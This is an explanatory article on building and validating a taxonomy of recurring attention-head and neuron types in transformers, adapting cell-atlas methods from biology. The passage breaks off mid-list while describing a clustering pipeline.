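# How to build and validate a taxonomy of recurring components across neural networks

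## Attention heads, neurons and the cell-type atlas

A taxonomy of neural-network components sorts the parts of trained networks into kinds that recur across networks. These parts are mostly the attention heads and neurons of transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to recover the algorithms inside a trained network by studying its parts. They have named many kinds of attention head, usually after closely studying one model on one task, and it is often unclear whether a name that fits one model also fits another. Biologists have worked on a similar problem with cells for more than 150 years, and interpretability researchers can adapt the procedure behind cell atlases, the reference catalogues of cell types.

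### Inside a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at a token position the residual stream. The model's components do all the computing, reading from the stream and adding their outputs to it. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit gives that token a higher predicted probability of coming next.

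Each layer has an attention part, whose heads work in parallel and move information between token positions. It also has a feed-forward part, or MLP, which processes each position separately and whose hidden units are the neurons. OpenAI released GPT-2 small in 2019, and interpretability researchers still use it heavily. It has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads, and 36,864 neurons.

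What a head does comes in two halves. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head scores how relevant each position $j$, up to and including $i$ itself, is to position $i$ by computing $x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j$ (leaving out a scaling constant). It then converts the scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. The full table of weights is the attention pattern. The head's output at position $i$ is

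$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j .$$

The QK matrix $W_{QK}$ is the product of the head's query and key weights and determines where the head attends. The OV matrix $W_{OV}$ is the product of its output and value weights and determines what information the head moves from there. Two heads with the same attention pattern can move different information.

A neuron is simpler than an attention head. It takes a weighted sum of the residual stream at one position, applies a nonlinear function to get a single number, and adds a fixed vector scaled by that number back into the stream. But neurons are harder to name because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Elhage and colleagues had little success finding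 interpretable neurons in language models, which helps explain why most of the well-known named component types are attention heads.

Researchers refer to a head by its layer and its place within the layer, as in "head 5 of layer 3". The layer number reflects the sequence in which layers run, but the place within the layer is arbitrary. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, and as *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out, the order of the heads in that sum is irrelevant. Li and Shen (2026) state in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* that if all four weight matrices of head 5 are swapped with those of head 9, the network computes exactly the same function. Reordering the neurons of a layer also leaves the function unchanged. Twelve heads allow about 479 million orderings per layer, all of which give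 the same network for every practical purpose.

Suppose someone trains the same architecture twice on the same data, with different random starting weights (a different seed) each time. Nothing in those weights favours slot 5 over slot 6 for a given job, so chance determines which slot ends up with which job. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, discusses nearly the same case, arguing that even when two models share an architecture and data, there is no intrinsic reason for a given head in layer 3 of one model to do the same thing as the head with the same number in the other. A head's depth is more consistent across runs. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, found that most heads have their best match at a similar layer in another run.

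Comparing raw weights does not solve the problem, because two heads can behave identically and have no weights in common. Li and Shen show that, after some rewriting of the normalization steps between layers, rotating the whole residual stream leaves the network's outputs unchanged, provided that every matrix reading from it or writing to it is rotated too. Inside a single head, multiplying the query weights by any invertible matrix and the key weights by its inverse transpose leaves every attention score unchanged, though some ways of encoding token position limit the choice of matrix. These changes inside the head do not affect the QK and OV products, but rotating the residual stream does. Neither affects attention patterns on a fixed text, because their rows and columns are token positions, which is why Bali and colleagues use these patterns to compare heads across runs.

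### Five named kinds of head

Since a head's number does not identify it, researchers name heads by what they do. A previous-token head attends from each token to the one just before it. Trott measures this, under the name "1-back attention", as the average share of a head's attention that lands on the preceding token:

$$R_h=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n}A_h(i,\,i-1)$$

for a sentence of $n$ tokens. A head that always attends one step back scores 1. A duplicate-token head attends from a token to an earlier occurrence of the same token.

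An induction head attends to the token that came after the earlier occurrence, and raises the probability that the same token will come next again. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, write the rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. One of their examples is a text that begins again, here with the positions numbered:

The (1) cat (2) sat (3) on (4) the (5) mat (6) . (7) The (8) cat (9)

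The mechanism uses two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the next position, so position 3 holds both "sat" and the information that "cat" came before it. In the later layer, the induction head forms its query at position 9 from the current token, "cat", and compares it with this copied information instead of with the tokens themselves. The head attends to the best match, position 3, and its OV matrix copies "sat", raising that token's logit. Once the model has produced "sat", the same steps at position 10 raise the logit of "on". A duplicate-token head at position 9 would have attended to position 2. Single-layer models do not form induction heads because they have no earlier head to copy the previous-token information.

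Induction doesn't depend on what the tokens are, so Olsson and colleagues test for it with random ones. They feed the model a random sequence, repeat it, and count a head as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and makes the model more likely to predict that token. Using random tokens rules out heads that merely attend to plausible next words. The scores form a continuum, but a clear subset of heads scores far above chance.

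Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified name-mover heads in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of one task in one model. They examined how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and traced most of this behavior to 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes. Duplicate-token heads, which *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists as heads 1 and 10 of layer 0 and head 0 of layer 3, detect that "John" has occurred before. Another group of heads uses that signal to direct attention away from "John". The name-mover heads then attend from the end of the sentence to the remaining name and copy it into the output. To check the copying, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of many names through each head's OV matrix and counted how often the same name was among the top five logits. All three name movers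 scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Successor heads map a token to the next one in a familiar sequence, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday" or "first" to "second". In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) assembled tokens from eight such sequences and passed each through the head's OV matrix. They counted a head as a successor head if, for more than half of the tokens, the correct successor scored higher than any other member of its sequence. They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

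These definitions rest on different kinds of evidence. Previous-token and duplicate-token heads are named mainly for where they attend. The successor test uses only a head's OV matrix, not where it attends, while the induction test uses both where a head attends and what it outputs, on artificial text. Name movers are known from one family of English sentences. A head can therefore meet two of the definitions, and Gould and colleagues found that successor heads also perform other functions. The five names are useful, but they do not yet sort each head into a single category.

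### How biologists build a cell atlas

Cell biology was in much the same position. *The Human Cell Atlas* (Regev, Teichmann and colleagues, 2017) describes how biologists classified cells by shape, location, function and molecular content, often without relating one criterion to another. The molecular markers they used were largely "discovered by accident or chosen for convenience". An atlas replaces this with a single broad measurement made in the same way on every cell, usually single-cell RNA sequencing. A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA, so counting the RNA molecules from each gene shows which genes the cell is using and how heavily. The result is a table with a row for each cell and a column for each gene.

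The rest of the procedure is fairly standard. Analysts discard damaged cells and bad readings, then compress the thousands of gene columns into far fewer combined dimensions. This loses little information because the activity of many genes rises and falls together. A clustering algorithm then groups cells with similar profiles. The analysts arrange these groups in a tree and check the result against evidence that the clustering did not use.

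The largest worked example for a mammalian brain is the mouse atlas by Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*. They profiled about 7 million cells, roughly 5% of the number in a mouse brain, and kept about 4.3 million after quality control. Repeated clustering produced a first version with 5,283 clusters. They then compared every pair of clusters and found 8,460 genes whose activity distinguished at least some of them. They arranged the clusters in a tree using only the genes for transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on and off, because those genes resolved the broad relationships best.

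They then used MERFISH, an imaging method that leaves cells in place, to measure 500 marker genes in thin slices of intact brain, and assigned each of another 4.3 million cells to its best-matching cluster. When they examined the clusters more closely, they found that some were noise, typically two cells read as one, or debris. They also found that the sample was short of certain midbrain and hindbrain types, which they filled in from another dataset. After they adjusted some memberships by hand, the atlas had about 4 million cells in four nested levels: 34 classes, 338 subclasses, 1,201 supertypes and 5,322 clusters.

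In a five-fold cross-validation, a classifier assigned cells to their original cluster with a median accuracy of 0.87, and to their original subclass with 0.98. This shows that the groups are separable and that the coarse levels are more reliable than the fine ones. But the labels and the marker genes came from the same data, so the test is partly circular. The imaging result is stronger evidence because it used different cells and a different method. It showed that clusters with distinct gene profiles tend to occupy distinct places in the brain.

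In applying the cell-type atlas approach to neural networks, heads or neurons correspond to cells, measurements of their behaviour to gene counts, layers to anatomy, and training runs to individual animals. The analogy is loose in at least two ways. Networks have no equivalent of the genome to supply a list of things to measure. They also contain far fewer examples of each type. The mouse atlas has about 750 cells per cluster on average, whereas GPT-2 small has three name-mover heads. A single network has too few heads to show that a type is real, so most of the evidence has to come from many networks.

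### Universality and the uses of a taxonomy

Studying many networks is useful only if they have parts in common. The universality hypothesis is that networks trained on similar tasks form similar internal parts. Olah and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as one of three claims they acknowledged were speculative. Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, was chiefly that detectors for curves and for a certain kind of texture boundary appear in several image classifiers. They wrote that if the strongest form of the hypothesis were true, one could imagine a "periodic table of visual features". If it were mostly false, they wrote, researchers would have to focus on a handful of socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) list universality among the main assumptions of mechanistic interpretability.

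The evidence for universality since then is mixed. Successor heads support it, though Gould and colleagues conclude from them only that a weak form holds. But *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, which examines how language models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare numbers, reports differences between model families. Models in the Qwen family share a consistent circuit with a few localized attention heads, while in models from other families the information used for the task emerges earlier and is spread over many components. It seems better to test universality separately for each kind of component than to accept or reject it as a whole, and a taxonomy can record where each type has been found.

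Such a record would let researchers carry findings from one model to the next. Wang and colleagues found that when they disabled the name movers in GPT-2 small, other heads took over the copying. To check whether a newer model has the same redundancy, researchers must first find its name movers, and they can't do that from a GPT-2 small location such as "head 9 of layer 9". Trott adds that a finding may carry over only partly, since two models might have heads with the same function that sit at different depths or appear at different points in training.

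A reference catalogue also makes new types easier to spot. Yao and colleagues published a tool, MapMyCells, that places cells from another laboratory's data in the mouse taxonomy. Cells that match no known type well are either poorly measured or missing from the atlas. A comparable tool for networks would run a standard set of measurements on a new model and label the components that match known types, so that people could spend their time on the rest.

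The third use is to stop one name from covering different things, as "induction head" already does. Olsson and colleagues admit that the original definition was vague and covered behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. They redefined the term by behaviour alone, because analysing the weights is much harder in large models. But Elhage and colleagues had noted that models that store token positions in the residual stream can produce the same behaviour with a second algorithm, which doesn't use the mechanism described above. A head that passes the random-token test could be running either algorithm.

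## What should count as a type

Whether the two induction algorithms count as one type or two depends on how a type is defined. Researchers have used at least three definitions: a named function, a cluster in a set of measurements, and a group that reappears in separate individuals. The choice affects which components enter a taxonomy and what evidence would remove them.

### Types as named functions

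Most names for attention heads describe a function. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) collects dozens of these names and sorts them into four stages taken from accounts of how people solve problems.

| Stage | What the heads do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge recalling | Bring in information stored in the weights | Memory heads, which recall attributes of something the text mentions |
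| In-context identification | Pick out structure, syntax and meaning in the prompt | Previous-token, duplicate-token and name-mover heads |
| Latent reasoning | Combine information to reach a result | Induction and successor heads |
| Expression preparation | Turn the result into output | Amplification heads, which strengthen the signal for the right letter in a multiple-choice question |

Under this definition, a researcher starts with a function, devises a score for it, and gives the function's name to every head that scores high enough. For retrieval heads, the score is how often a head gives its highest attention to the token it is supposed to fetch from a long text. Readers learn something useful from the name, and anyone can run the same test on a new model. But the list can only contain functions that somebody thought to look for, and the other heads end up in a leftover category.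 *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) labels some heads of a two-layer model as previous-token, current-token or induction heads, and calls the rest "multigram heads" because removing one tends to hurt the prediction of common token sequences.

A score also needs a cutoff. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose combined output represents the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. The top 2% of heads on each score overlapped little, and the paper concludes that the two kinds are mostly distinct. Yet in most models the function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. With a cutoff of 10%, many heads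 would have counted as both types.

The score also has to cover the right part of the head. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), a search for training examples that promote induction worked less well when the researchers scored only a head's attention pattern and ignored what the head writes.

The four stages are useful for organizing the literature, but they should not count as types. Zheng and colleagues do not use a score to assign heads to stages. They put name movers under in-context identification because these heads carry names to the end of the prompt, but name movers also write the answer, which sounds more like expression preparation. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the stages may overlap and that researchers have studied many of the named heads in only a few models, or only in toy ones.

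### Types as clusters of measurements

Biologists who study the neocortex, the largest part of the mammalian brain, had similar trouble. A 2005 convention gave them a standard vocabulary for inhibitory nerve cells but not a usable classification. Their datasets were small, and they disagreed on whether to classify cells first by shape, electrical behaviour, molecular markers, developmental origin or something else. Most publications defined chandelier cells the same way, but the definition of basket cells, a major subtype, was much less clear.

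*A community-based transcriptomics classification and nomenclature of neocortical cell types* (Yuste, Hawrylycz and colleagues, 2020) proposed a definition of a cell type that is operational, probabilistic and hierarchical. It is operational because a type is whatever group a stated statistical procedure finds in a stated set of measurements, starting with gene activity. No short list of markers is necessary and sufficient for membership. The definition is probabilistic because a cell belongs to each type with some probability, so it can fall between two types. It is hierarchical because types nest inside broader ones, so many disputes about whether to split a group become choices about which level of the tree to use.

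For a head with measurements $x$, the probability of belonging to type $k$ would be

$$P(k\mid x)=\frac{\pi_k\,p(x\mid k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,p(x\mid j)},$$

where $\pi_k$ is how common the type is and $p(x\mid k)$ is how likely a member of it is to produce those measurements. It is easy to misread these numbers. A head with a probability of 0.6 for "induction" and 0.4 for "previous-token" is a head whose type is uncertain. It is not a head that does both jobs, because the probabilities compete and must add up to one. A head with two jobs needs two separate labels, each with its own probability.

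Under this definition, the types depend on which measurements researchers choose, and they must choose before they can see any types. Yuste and colleagues therefore ask that different statistical methods return the same groups and that a different kind of data support them. The tree also calls for more caution in networks than in brains. Cells develop from common precursors, and Yuste and colleagues note that the tree of cortical cells appears to mirror that development. A clustering algorithm also arranges attention heads in a tree, but heads have no common ancestors, so the tree shows only how similar they are.

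### Types that hold across individuals

A cluster can be statistically solid in one individual and absent from others. Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024) found this in the fruit fly, as they report in *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*. They were labelling FlyWire, a connectome (a map of nerve cells and their connections) of one fly's whole brain, with 139,255 cells. An earlier connectome, the hemibrain, covers about half of another fly's brain. Its makers had sorted its cells by shape into 5,235 types, most of them previously undescribed. Schlegel and colleagues planned to find the same types in FlyWire and carry the labels over. They treated each type as a prediction, and counted it as confirmed if a distinct group of cells with the same properties appeared in both FlyWire hemispheres.

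They found 2,920 of the types (56%) unambiguously in FlyWire. Another 664 (13%) matched only after merging or splitting, and they could not find the remaining 1,651 (32%). Yet from a sample they checked by hand, they estimated that 99% of hemibrain cells have a cell of very similar shape in FlyWire. The mismatches were therefore mostly in the boundaries between types. For neural networks, this means that a good match for every head in a second run would not show that the types are right.

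The hemibrain cuts some cells short, which explains part of the failure but apparently not most of it. Schlegel and colleagues often found "daisy-chains", in which type A resembles B, B resembles C and C resembles D, with no clear line between neighbours, although A and D are too different to share a type. The hemibrain team had preferred to split types when in doubt, reasoning that others could merge them later. Comparison with a second brain often showed that the cells needed regrouping instead. For one group of 897 cells, Schlegel and colleagues ignored the old labels and typed the cells again using three hemispheres, two from FlyWire and one from the hemibrain. The 146 old types became 114, and a third of the new types combined cells from several old types in ways that no simple merge or split could produce.

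They therefore proposed a new definition, which requires every member of a type to be "quantitatively more similar to cells in a different brain" than to any other cell in its own. To apply it, they cluster the cells of all three hemispheres together and take the smallest clusters that contain cells from every hemisphere in roughly equal numbers, which they call balanced clusters. For example, the hemibrain type AOTU063 has six cells in each hemisphere. These cells form one group when clustered by shape but two when clustered by their connections. Each of the two groups has the same number of cells from every hemisphere, which suggests that the type should be split.

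The missing types might still turn up on closer inspection, though Schlegel and colleagues think most will not. They recommend using at least three hemispheres, partly because the two halves of one brain can share the same quirks. When they added a third hemisphere for a subset of types defined from two, 70% of those types survived with minor edits. In a 2023 preprint, *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes*, they had already cautioned against defining types from a single connectome. Anyone who applies this definition to neural networks needs several training runs from the start and has to leave out any group found in only one, however striking it is.

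### A rule for attention heads

To apply the fly definition to heads, let $s(h,g)$ be the similarity between two heads on some agreed measure. Bali and colleagues use the cosine similarity of the heads' attention patterns, averaged over a fixed set of prompts. Read literally, the definition accepts head $h$ from run $m$ if

$$\min_{n\neq m}\;\max_{g\in n}\, s(h,g)\;>\;\max_{h'\in m,\;h'\neq h} s(h,h').$$

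In words, every other run must contain a head that resembles $h$ more closely than any other head in its own run does.

The literal rule fails when a model has several copies of a type. Suppose runs A and B each have two induction heads, and all four are nearly interchangeable, with a similarity of 0.96 within a run and 0.95 between runs. Each head's nearest neighbour is then the other copy in its own run, so the rule rejects all four, even though they are a clear example of a recurring type. Balanced clusters, which contain equal numbers of heads from each run, avoid this problem. The smallest such cluster here contains all four heads, so they count as one type with two copies per run.

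Now suppose the copies have specialised. The first head in A matches the first in B at 0.97, the second in A matches the second in B at 0.97, and every other pair matches at 0.90. The smallest balanced clusters are the two pairs that match at 0.97, so there are two types, each with one copy in A and one in B.

Real induction heads show some specialisation. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues studied a two-layer model with two induction heads. By the end of training, the heads were nearly identical on an estimate of how much information it takes to specify a head's weights. When the researchers repeated the estimate on computer code alone, one head scored significantly higher. Removing that head did the most damage on repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that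 some induction heads in GPT-2 small mainly act when a long stretch of preceding text matches, while others generally act on short matches. Neither result is enough to split the type, because the fly rule requires the same pair of specialists to appear in other runs.

The requirement of equal numbers is harder to apply to attention heads. In a replication included with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research looked for previous-token and induction heads in two-layer models and found "often one of each", but Wang, Hoogland and colleagues' model has two induction heads. In flies too, about one cell type in three differs in number between the two brains, and one kind of cell involved in memory is almost twice as common in FlyWire as in the hemibrain. The number of heads also depends on the cutoff used to classify them. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024)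 plots the induction strength of all eight second-layer heads in each of five training runs, and stronger heads do better when they are the only head left working in that layer. A weak copy in one run may fall just below the cutoff in another, so it seems better to require that a type appear in every run and to record the number of copies as a property of the type.

The comparison with a head's neighbours is still worth keeping. Bali and colleagues compared each head with the others in its layer and with heads in other runs. Heads in early and late layers match well across runs, but they also resemble the other heads in their layer. Middle-layer heads are the most distinct from their neighbours and match worst across runs. Bali and colleagues used a head's average similarity to its neighbours rather than its similarity to the closest one, so this is not a direct test of the fly rule. But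 it suggests that a high match score in an early layer is weak evidence for a type, because many of the head's neighbours might have scored nearly as well.

### In what respect two heads are the same

The fly definition leaves open what "similar" means. Schlegel and colleagues used shape, connections or both, depending on the cells. For networks, Trott lists five ways in which parts of two models can correspond:

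- **Function:** they meet the same functional definition, wherever they are.
- **Position:** they occupy the same layer, or the same relative depth.
- **Development:** they appear at a similar point in training.
- **Relation:** they interact with other components in the same way, as an induction head does with a previous-token head.
- **Configuration:** they correspond to the same region or structure in the space of weights or activations.

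Trott considers function the only strictly necessary standard. Agreement in the other respects makes it more plausible that two heads are the same, and disagreement is also informative. For example, Trott found that previous-token heads agreed much more closely in timing than in layer. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) also examines timing and location, for heads that help resolve ambiguous words in nine training runs of one small model.

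Trott argues that even if function is enough, the other four respects are still needed because different systems often perform the same computation in different ways, as they do in evolution, and function alone would hide this. The two induction algorithms are an example. Trott also argues that even if automated tools can soon find the circuits of any new model from scratch, so that nobody needs to generalize from old ones, researchers will still need terms for what the many separate descriptions have in common.

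Trott considers induction heads promising because they match in function, timing, relation and relative depth. Configuration, a fifth criterion, is the hardest to check because two runs can compute the same thing in rotated coordinates, which researchers have to align before comparing the runs.

A property used in the similarity measure can't also serve as independent evidence for the resulting types. If the measure counts heads in the same layer as more similar, for example, the types will have consistent layers by construction. It is safer to cluster heads by what they do and keep timing, depth and relations for testing the clusters. The three definitions can also be combined, using clustering to find candidate types, recurrence across runs to choose which to accept, and functional tests to name them. A type is then a cluster that has passed stated tests, including recurrence in other networks.

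### Where the comparison with cells breaks down

Most nerve cells in a fly's central brain come from about 120 identified stem cells per hemisphere, each of which produces its own recognizable family. This lineage gives biologists evidence that does not depend on shape or connections, and Schlegel and colleagues would not put two cells with similar connections in one type if they came from different lineages. Attention heads have no equivalent, because the heads in a layer start from random weights and no genome determines their functions. If the same types appear in every run, the cause has to be the architecture, the data and the training procedure.

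Training history is the nearest substitute for lineage, and it gives some information about a head's type. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues tracked their estimate of each head's complexity through training and clustered the curves by shape. The clusters matched the types they had assigned by function. But a head's function can change during training. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole concepts. In OLMo-2-7b, some of the strongest concept-copying heads had high token-copying scores earlier in training. A head's type therefore describes it at one checkpoint, a saved state of the model during training.

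Position is less useful for matching attention heads across networks than for matching cells across brains. Schlegel and colleagues could warp one fly's brain onto another's and look for a cell's counterpart in the corresponding place. Heads within a layer can be reordered without changing the network's output, so the layer is the only part of a head's position that can be compared across networks.

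The most serious difference may be that one head often has several roles. Kissane and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to break activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, they inspected the ten features most closely tied to it, and they estimated that at least 90% of the heads have multiple unrelated roles. The estimate rests on human judgments about features from one method, so the exact figure could well change. But if it is even roughly right, a taxonomy that gives each head one label will describe most heads incompletely.

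In other ways, networks are much easier to study. Schlegel and colleagues attribute part of their method's success to having every cell in each dataset instead of a sample, and researchers always have every component of a network. They can also read all the weights exactly, run any input as often as they like, and train another network if they have the computing power.

They can also replace a component with its own definition and measure the effect on the model's loss. Scherlis swapped an induction head's attention pattern for an idealized one that attends only to the first token and to exact matches of the induction rule. This recovered about 65% of the loss difference from removing the head. Allowing matches two tokens long recovered another 10%. The simple definition therefore accounts for about two thirds of what the head's attention contributes. Biologists have no comparable way to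 measure how well a cell fits its type.

### Real divisions or useful summaries

Some researchers would say that a good taxonomy discovers divisions that exist whether or not anyone looks for them. The best evidence that a taxonomy has done this is agreement between methods that could have disagreed. Yuste and colleagues report an essentially perfect match between the 15 types of bipolar cell in the mouse retina defined by gene activity, electrical recordings and electron microscopy. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues found the same kind of evidence in a small model, where training curves matched functional labels. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* also provides such evidence, because its token-copying and concept-copying scores are uncorrelated across heads.

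On the other view, types are summaries that people make of components that are similar to varying degrees. The daisy-chains in the fly brain support this, as does the correlation between induction and function-vector scores. Types can be useful even if some of their boundaries are arbitrary. Replacing individual cells with their types reduces the fly connectome from 131,811 typed cells to 8,453 nodes, which makes it far easier to reason about. Yuste and colleagues warn that adopting rigid types too early would obscure real variation, and expect that the final account may range from sharply separate types to vague ones.

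If a type is a real division, its boundary should stay the same as researchers add runs and measurements, whereas the boundary of a summary should shift with the sample and the purpose of the classification. Both happened in the fly, where more than half of the proposed types held up in a second brain and about a third could not be found again. There is no reason to expect one view to fit every type in neural networks either.

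## Choosing the text, the units and the measurements

Before clustering, researchers choose which text to feed the network, which of its parts to treat as rows in the data table, and which properties to record as columns. A cell atlas gets its columns from the genome, but researchers have to invent the columns for a network. If two types differ only in a property that nobody measured, clustering won't separate them.

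### The input text

Prompts written for one task are useful for studying that task but are a poor basis for a taxonomy. On Wang and colleagues' sentences about Mary and John, 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads were responsible for most of the model's performance. Clustering all 144 on those sentences would group the other 118 by how they behave on a task that doesn't need them. In *HeadVis*, which describes Anthropic's tool for inspecting attention heads, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) conclude that a head's behaviour on broad text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

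Olsson and colleagues used repeated random tokens because they isolate induction from everything else. Luger and colleagues compute a similar induction score on ordinary text, and both versions count only literal repetition. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the early-layer induction heads often copy literally, but the middle-layer ones match more loosely. When one of them reaches "gleam" in a poem, it attends to the line break after "dream" because the words rhyme. Others match words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle". The induction score does not measure these looser matches, and random strings would hardly ever trigger them. Random tokens can therefore supply one column of the table, but the other columns need ordinary text.

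The choice of sample can change the groups. *Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) clusters the heads of the same kinds of image model on two image collections, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. The heads of the last layers stand apart from the rest on both, but the finer groups change. In one model, the third cluster contains heads from the final three layers on CIFAR-100, but heads scattered through the network on ImageNet-1K. The equivalent check for a language model is to cluster on two different samples, such as prose and code, and to be suspicious of any group that appears in only one.

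Text length matters too. Bali and colleagues recomputed their match scores between training runs with prompts of 5 to 50 tokens, and the scores fell sharply as the prompts grew. They attribute the fall to the more varied interactions between tokens in longer text, but some of it may be simple arithmetic. If one head always attends to the previous token and another always attends to the first token, their patterns in a prompt of $n$ tokens agree only in the first two rows, so their cosine similarity is $2/n$. That is 0.4 for 5 tokens and 0.04 for 50, although the heads are equally different in both cases. Very short prompts therefore make unlike heads look alike, and they leave little room for the repeated text that induction heads respond to. If both heads attend mostly to the first token, that can inflate their similarity at any prompt length.

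### Inactive heads

Cell atlases discard damaged cells because readings from them are unreliable. The nearest equivalent in a network is a head that adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Its attention pattern looks normal, so a clustering algorithm would still assign it to a group.

Researchers used to identify inactive heads by their attention to the first token. A head multiplies each token's vector by its value weights to get a value vector, then outputs an average of these value vectors, weighted by attention. If nearly all the attention goes to a first token whose value vector is close to zero, the output is also close to zero. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared this criterion with 11 others in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They set the outputs of the heads flagged on each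 input to zero and measured the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. On average, they could zero more than 12% of the heads and keep accuracy within 1% of the original.

The average size of a head's output, divided by the average for its layer, was the best criterion for identifying inactive heads in 8 of the 14 models and among the top three in 13. Attention to the first token missed more than 7% of inactive heads, since a head can also produce almost no output by spreading its attention over several tokens with tiny value vectors. Dividing by the layer average is necessary because raw sizes vary with depth. In Llama-3.2-3B, a value vector of length 1.0 may be the largest in the first layer and the smallest in the last.

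A head that is inactive on some text may work well on other text. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues describe an experiment in which Guo and colleagues (2024) found that the effect of removing a head from Llama-2-7B could depend on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub. It therefore seems better to flag inactive heads than to delete them. A researcher can record the share of texts on which each head is active and take its other measurements only from those texts. A head that is inactive on every text stays in the table with its flag, because the sample may not have included the kind of text on which it is active.

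### What goes in the rows

The architecture defines the boundaries of an attention head, but the computation may not divide along the same boundaries. A neuron writes in a single direction, so if it responds to several unrelated things, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. A GPT-2 small head can write in up to 64 directions, so, as Luger and colleagues point out, it can do several unrelated jobs and keep their outputs separate without relying on other components.

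Attention heads are an imperfect unit, but for now they are the most practical one. Some researchers suspect that better units exist, which they call attentional features, but nobody yet knows how to extract them. The available methods learn features that each write in only one direction. Induction copies whatever token comes up, which takes many directions, so these methods split it across many features. A table with those features as rows would break up induction heads, the best-established type of head, before clustering began.

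Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of key and value weights. Those heads have identical values for any measurement of the shared weights, so they would cluster together because of the architecture rather than anything the model learned. Each head still has its own query weights and attention patterns, so researchers can give it its own row if they leave measurements of the shared weights out of the columns.

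### Attention patterns

The oldest measurements of heads summarize where they attend. Guan, Leng and colleagues (2020), in *How Far Does BERT Look At*, measured the 384 heads of BERT-large, a language model that reads text in both directions. They described each head with 21 numbers. One is the share of attention that a token pays to itself. Four cover attention to the comma, the full stop and two marker tokens that BERT adds to its input. The other 16 cover distance. For a text of $L$ tokens, the share of attention in distance window $i$ is

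$$F(i)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{s=1}^{L}\;\sum_{t=iL/16}^{(i+1)L/16}A(s,\,s\pm t),$$

where $A(s,s\pm t)$ is the attention from position $s$ to the positions $t$ steps before and after it. The 21 numbers add up to one. Guan and colleagues averaged them over 1,000 samples from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, and grouped the heads with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of a preset number of centres.

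With four centres, they got one group of heads that spreads its attention widely ("dense"), one that attends to nearby tokens ("diagonal"), one that attends mostly to the special tokens ("vertical") and one that mixes dense and vertical. They then removed each group from a BERT model trained for SQuAD, which normally gets 82.9% of the answers right. Without the diagonal heads, its accuracy fell to 4.6%. Without the vertical heads, it was still 81.4%, but when they made those heads attend evenly to all tokens instead, it fell to 53.2%. The vertical heads seem to have little effect while they attend mostly to the special tokens, but to reduce accuracy when they are made to attend elsewhere.

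So even features this crude separated heads that matter from heads that mostly don't, but they would not recover the named types. In a passage of 160 tokens, each window covers 10 positions, so a previous-token head looks nearly the same as a head that attends five tokens back. The $\pm$ sign also merges attention to earlier tokens with attention to later ones. An induction head attends to wherever the last repetition was, so averaged over many texts it would look like a head that attends diffusely to distant tokens. Guan and colleagues found that about 96% of heads kept their cluster when they refitted the clustering on random halves of the data, which shows that the features are reliable but not that they are the right ones.

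Averaging over texts has another cost. Suppose some feature equals +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half for one head, and 0 on every prompt for another. Both heads average 0. *Motifs in Attention Patterns of Large Language Models*, a project with interactive tools for comparing heads, keeps this variation. The pipeline has five steps:

1. Run several language models on a diverse set of prompts and save every attention pattern.
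2. Compute a set of hand-made features from each pattern.
3. Put the features on a common scale and compress them with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few combinations of features that vary most.
4. Treat each head as a cloud of points, with one point per pattern, and measure the distance between every pair of clouds.
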